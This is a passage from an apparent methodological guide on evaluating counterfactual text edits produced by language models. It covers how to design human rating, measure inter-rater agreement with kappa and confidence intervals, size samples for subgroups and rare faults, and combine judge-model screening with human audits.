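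Raters should also label some unedited texts and some human edits, mixed at random with the generated edits. If they give the expected label to 95% of the unedited texts but only 70% of the generated edits, the problem is probably the edits. If the figure is 70% for both, the problem is more likely to be the raters, the instructions or the original labels.

Raters should also judge naturalness before they see the original, because afterwards they may judge the edit by how much it differs. But they need the original beside the edit to notice a switch from African American English to standard English. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, includes a good question for this comparison: how likely is it that the same person wrote the second text, in a parallel world where one fact was different? Its edits averaged 4.44 out of 5 on this question and 4.85 on fluency.

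When raters list the changes, software can highlight the words that differ. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) did this for people who checked edited research papers. Highlighting helps raters notice that "17 years" has become "30 years", but it can also draw their attention away from words that should have changed and didn't. For example, if a viewer now finds a film very funny but is still "screwed up from it", the unchanged phrase would not be highlighted. The form should therefore ask separately whether any unchanged passage no longer fits.

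The list must cover every group reference, not only the one under study. Otherwise it will miss changes such as the one from a Muslim woman to a Jewish man, which Fryer and colleagues' rating axes didn't cover.

Raters should underline any harmful or false content and name the fault. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026) offers a partial model for the rating form. Three raters assessed 534 image captions that a language model had altered, and recorded the type of edit, any explicit negation, and any harmful or biased content. A form for counterfactual text would also need a place to record false claims about real people. Raters should look up claims about real people, because an invented detail such as the footballer's trip to Dubai can sound natural.

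### Why not just ask whether the edit is good?

General rating scales are less informative than they look. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated explanations of classifiers that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was or whether a patient had heart disease. Each explanation was a table of original and changed values. Participants rated five qualities, including plausibility, sufficient detail and satisfaction.

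The five ratings were so closely correlated that a single underlying dimension accounted for 74% of the variation. Domnich and colleagues likewise found that nearly all of their eight qualities correlated with one another. Good explanations may be good in every way, but it is at least as likely that people form one overall impression and report it several times. A question such as "Did the person's gender change?" has an answer that doesn't depend on whether the rater likes the text.

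Preferences also vary by subject. In Liedeker and colleagues' study, people preferred explanations with fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but more comprehensive ones for obesity. Across all 85 explanations, only one of seven automatic measures correlated significantly with overall quality, and the correlation was just 0.31. That measure compares how close the edited example is to real examples of its new class and to those of the other classes. Agreement between two classifiers is a useful safeguard against adversarial edits, but it had almost no correlation with people's preferences.

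These results come from tables of features, so they may not carry over to reviews or social media posts. But they show the risk of relying on closeness or user satisfaction instead of checking the edits.

### Extra checks for each use

If a counterfactual is meant to explain a model's decision, that model has to be run again on the exact text that people will read, in a new conversation if it is a chatbot. This catches cases where the generator's edits don't change the decision as intended. The raters' list of changes also shows which changes to test separately, as with "sequel" and "slow".

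A chatbot can give different answers to the same text, so a single run may mislead. *Would this change your answer?* measures how often a behaviour occurs before and after an edit. It treats the claim that the edit matters as true if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes by 15 or less. Its benchmark leaves out changes between these thresholds, but an evaluator should report the size of the change in every case.

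Training data needs correct labels whatever a classifier predicts, so the raters' blind labels should replace the intended ones wherever the two differ. Someone also has to count the listed changes across the whole sample, because no rater would notice from one pair that most edits from "sexist" to "not sexist" delete a group's name. If most do, the name becomes a cue for the "sexist" label.

In a fairness test, raters should reject any edit that changes more than the group reference, even if it reads well.

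### Who should do the rating?

Suh and colleagues found that many papers did not report participants' expertise, education or relationship to the researchers. Many used college students to judge systems meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Students are a reasonable choice for film reviews, but a fluent reader who can spot a contradiction in a medical explanation may not know that a change it suggests is dangerous.

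For hate speech and sexism, the raters should include members of the groups the texts mention and speakers of the dialects in the data. These raters are more likely to recognise a coded insult, or to know when a word that looks like a slur is friendly in context. Each group needs several raters, because one person can't speak for a whole group.

Paid online raters also need quality control. Domnich and colleagues used a hidden attention check, response times and questions with obvious answers, such as whether it is feasible to change one's place of birth. They excluded 10 of 206 respondents. Such checks should target only carelessness, because excluding people for often disagreeing with the majority would remove perspectives that a study of hate speech needs.

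### What agreement can and can't show

At least two people should rate each text independently, and researchers should report how well they agreed before any discussion. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, two people agreed on 84% of yes-or-no judgements (kappa 0.68), but on only 68% when the same question had five levels (kappa 0.54). Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that can handle more than two raters and missing answers.

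For rare faults, the raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading. Suppose two raters each mark 5 texts out of 100 as stereotyped, with only one text in common. They agree on 92% of the texts, mostly because both left 91 unmarked. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16. It is plainest to report that the raters marked nine different texts between them and agreed on one.

Low agreement can come from careless raters, vague instructions or real disagreement. The unedited texts help separate these causes. If the same people agree about obvious cases but not about borderline jokes, carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. Written reasons also help, because they show whether two raters understood the question differently or only disagreed about the answer.

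Evaluators should report real differences of opinion between raters, which a majority vote would hide. For example, Flan-T5 wrote that men are less willing to take risks than women. Some readers will call this sexist because it generalises about the sexes, while others will see a claim that research could confirm or refute. If three out of five raters call it sexist, a training set can record 60% instead of "yes", or leave the text out. Votes should also be reported separately for each group of raters, because in a panel of ten with two Muslim members, the other eight can outvote them on every comment about Islam.

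This kind of disagreement doesn't affect a counterfactual explanation's validity, since only the explained model's decision has to change. It still matters to the people who read the explanation.

### How many texts?

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that works without human annotation. It finds surface patterns that a classifier uses as shortcuts, and GPT-4o edits texts to remove these patterns while keeping the true label. Qwen3-32B then rejects edits that seem to change the label. If someone checked 50 edits that such a system had accepted and found the label right for 45, then 10% of the checked edits would have the wrong label.

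That is 90%, but another 50 edits would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval estimates a plausible range for the true share. For an observed share p among n texts, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 45 of 50 labels are correct, the interval is about 79% to 96%. The system might get one label in 25 wrong or one in five, and those error rates would call for very different decisions. If a second system got 49 out of 50 right, its interval would be about 90% to nearly 100%. The intervals overlap, and a gap of four texts could easily be due to chance, so these samples wouldn't establish that the second system is better.

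Results for subgroups are much less certain. If 10 of the texts concern one religion and 9 are valid, the share is again 90%, but the interval is about 60% to 98%. An evaluation still needs subgroup results, because an average can hide a serious failure. If only 60% of edits are valid for a dialect that makes up 5% of the collection, and 95% are valid for the other texts, the overall figure is still 93%.

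If about 5% of the texts are in a particular dialect, a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten of them. Sampling each important group separately is better, with perhaps 100 texts from each, and the results can then be weighted by the groups' true sizes to get the overall figure. Evaluators should also report results by label and type of edit, since turning a harmless post into a hateful one is a different task from the reverse, and adding "not" fails in different ways from replacing a noun.

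Finding rare faults requires even larger samples. If 2% of edits contain a vicious stereotype, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. A sample of about 150 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Several edits of the same original also provide less evidence than the same number of edits of different originals, because they tend to succeed or fail together. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* reports that 88% of 92 edits to papers' reasoning were correct, but those edits came from only 10 papers. If results within a paper had a correlation of 0.1, the 92 edits would provide about as much evidence as 51 independent ones.

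More raters can't make up for too few texts. Liedeker and colleagues collected 2,004 sets of ratings, about 24 for each explanation. The averages were fairly stable, although individual raters agreed poorly. But with just 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. When the question has a definite answer, such as whether a review is positive, three raters per text are usually enough, and the rest of the budget is better spent on more texts.

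### Can language models replace the raters?

Domnich and colleagues tested whether models could predict human ratings. Their respondents rated 30 counterfactual explanations, such as advice to increase one's income, on eight qualities. The models had to predict whether the average rating for each quality was low, medium or high, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. GPT-4 reached up to 63% without further training. Two Llama models reached 85% after fine-tuning on most of the ratings.

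The 85% figure is probably too high, because the models in that test had already seen ratings of the same scenarios for other qualities, and ratings of different qualities tend to be correlated. On entirely new scenarios, the best model scored 81%. The test contained only 48 ratings, so these figures are rough.

The best model did worst on trust, which is whether respondents believed the suggested change would bring about the desired outcome. Trust is the closest of the eight qualities to validity, and the model scored 50% on it for new scenarios. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict individual people, its accuracy was about 90% for three of them and 66% for the fourth. Domnich and colleagues conclude that models can complement human evaluation but not replace it.

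Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models rate counterfactual text as people do. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely. In the study, 48 people and several judge models rated the trustworthiness and coherence of explanations from original and quantized models. The judge models mostly agreed with one another, but their agreement with people was weak and sometimes negative, especially for counterfactuals. Agreement among judge models is therefore not enough to show that people would rate the text the same way.

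In the *iFlip* study by Wang and colleagues, three judge models and three people rated edits of ten news articles, and agreement between the models and people had an alpha of 0.72. Both groups clearly preferred *iFlip* to two simpler methods. People gave it 5.13 out of 6 for overall satisfaction and the others less than 3.

Judge models may be able to detect a large difference in quality but not a small one, which would reconcile the two results. Quantization changed the human ratings of counterfactuals by only 1.3%, while *iFlip* was far ahead of the other methods. In the *iFlip* scores, the two simpler methods were close together, and the judges ranked them in the opposite order from the people on all three criteria. This fits the same explanation, though with ten articles it could be noise.

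Whether a model can replace human evaluators also depends on the question. In *RFEval* (2026), a model identified what position a piece of reasoning took and whether it pointed out a flaw. The model agreed with people as much as they agreed with one another, with kappas of about 0.92 and 0.70, respectively. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found that models were good substitutes for people when judging whether an explanation of a software failure gave the cause, but not when judging whether it was suitably brief. The human raters weren't unanimous about the brevity of any explanation, so there was often no single human answer for a model to match.

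Models can't be fully trusted even with the narrow task of labeling counterfactuals. In *Truth or Twist?*, the best judge model's flip rates differed from the human flip rates by an average of about 23 points. Counterfactual edits are harder to label than ordinary text because they often mix evidence for two labels, such as a new verdict and the remains of the old review.

Specialist subjects are even harder. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on 30 documents from human rights cases. The models mostly reached only fair agreement with the expert, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample was too small for even that result to be reliable.

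Judge models also need the same blinding as people. Nguyen and colleagues, who built CEval, found in a separate 2024 study that language models tended strongly to agree with whatever label they were given, even when it was wrong, though GPT-4 was less prone to this. A prompt such as "Is this review now positive?" risks the same error. The judge should receive only the edited text and the list of possible labels.

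Most of these judges are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, which may well do better. A team can check this cheaply by having people label a sample of its own texts and comparing their labels with the judge's.

### Screening by machine, auditing by hand

The reason to use models at all is the cost of human rating. Participants in Wang, Feldhus and colleagues' study took an average of 45 minutes to rate 15 explanations, or three minutes each. At that speed, having three people rate every edit would take a total of 30 hours for 200 edits and 3,000 hours for 20,000, roughly the number CREST generated for film reviews. Liedeker and colleagues paid their participants about £11 an hour. At that rate, rating 200 edits would cost £330 and rating 20,000 would cost £33,000, and specialists would cost far more.

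A sensible compromise is to have software screen everything and people audit a sample. Simple programs can remove empty outputs, exact copies and text in the wrong language. A judge model from a different family than the generator can then label each remaining edit several times.

People should read any edit that splits the judge's votes. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) used three votes from a model to decide whether a predicted request would produce the same edit as a user's real one. A person who couldn't see the votes agreed with the model's verdict in 95% of the unanimous cases but in only two of the four split ones. Four cases are too few to prove much, but if only 4% of texts produce split votes, reading them all takes little work.

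People should also check random samples of both the accepted and the rejected edits. The accepted sample shows how many errors remain, and the rejected one shows whether the judge is discarding good but difficult texts. The two can then give an estimate of overall validity. In the earlier example of a judge that accepts 75 texts out of 100, people would find that 84% of the accepted texts and 28% of the rejected ones are valid:

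0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.70

This is the true figure, and the calculation doesn't require the judge to be good. A bad judge only makes the screening less useful.

If the audit finds a recurring fault, the team has to change the generator or the filter and then audit a new sample. Deleting only the bad texts in the sample would leave the same fault in the thousands that nobody read.

### How much checking is enough?

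The amount of checking should depend on who could be harmed by an error. One way to set it is to choose the highest error rate, e, that would be acceptable, and then read enough texts that a worse generator would probably have been caught. If n texts contain no errors, there is 95% confidence that the rate is below e when

(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the texts contain an error, evaluators need to read 59 randomly chosen texts and find no errors. For a limit of 1%, they need to read 299. If they find an error, they need to read more texts to reach the same confidence.

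For an experiment with film reviews, 59 texts may be plenty, and a higher error rate might do no harm, since CREST's classifier did not get visibly worse when trained on many doubtful labels at a very low weight. A hate-speech filter can silence people, and 21% wrong labels in the training data may have weakened Sen and colleagues' classifiers. For such a filter, the error limit should apply separately to each group and each direction of edit. Checking four groups and two directions against a 5% limit would take at least 472 texts. With three raters spending three minutes each per text, that is about 71 hours of work, a small expense compared with the cost of running a moderation system.

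Checking a sample of counterfactuals is not enough when people will act on them. For example, a patient may be told that a blood pressure of 110 would have lowered his predicted risk. Even if 98% of the system's counterfactuals are valid, his could be among the 2% that are not. The system should rerun the explained model on every such edit before anyone sees it, and a clinician should check that the suggested change is safe and possible for that patient.
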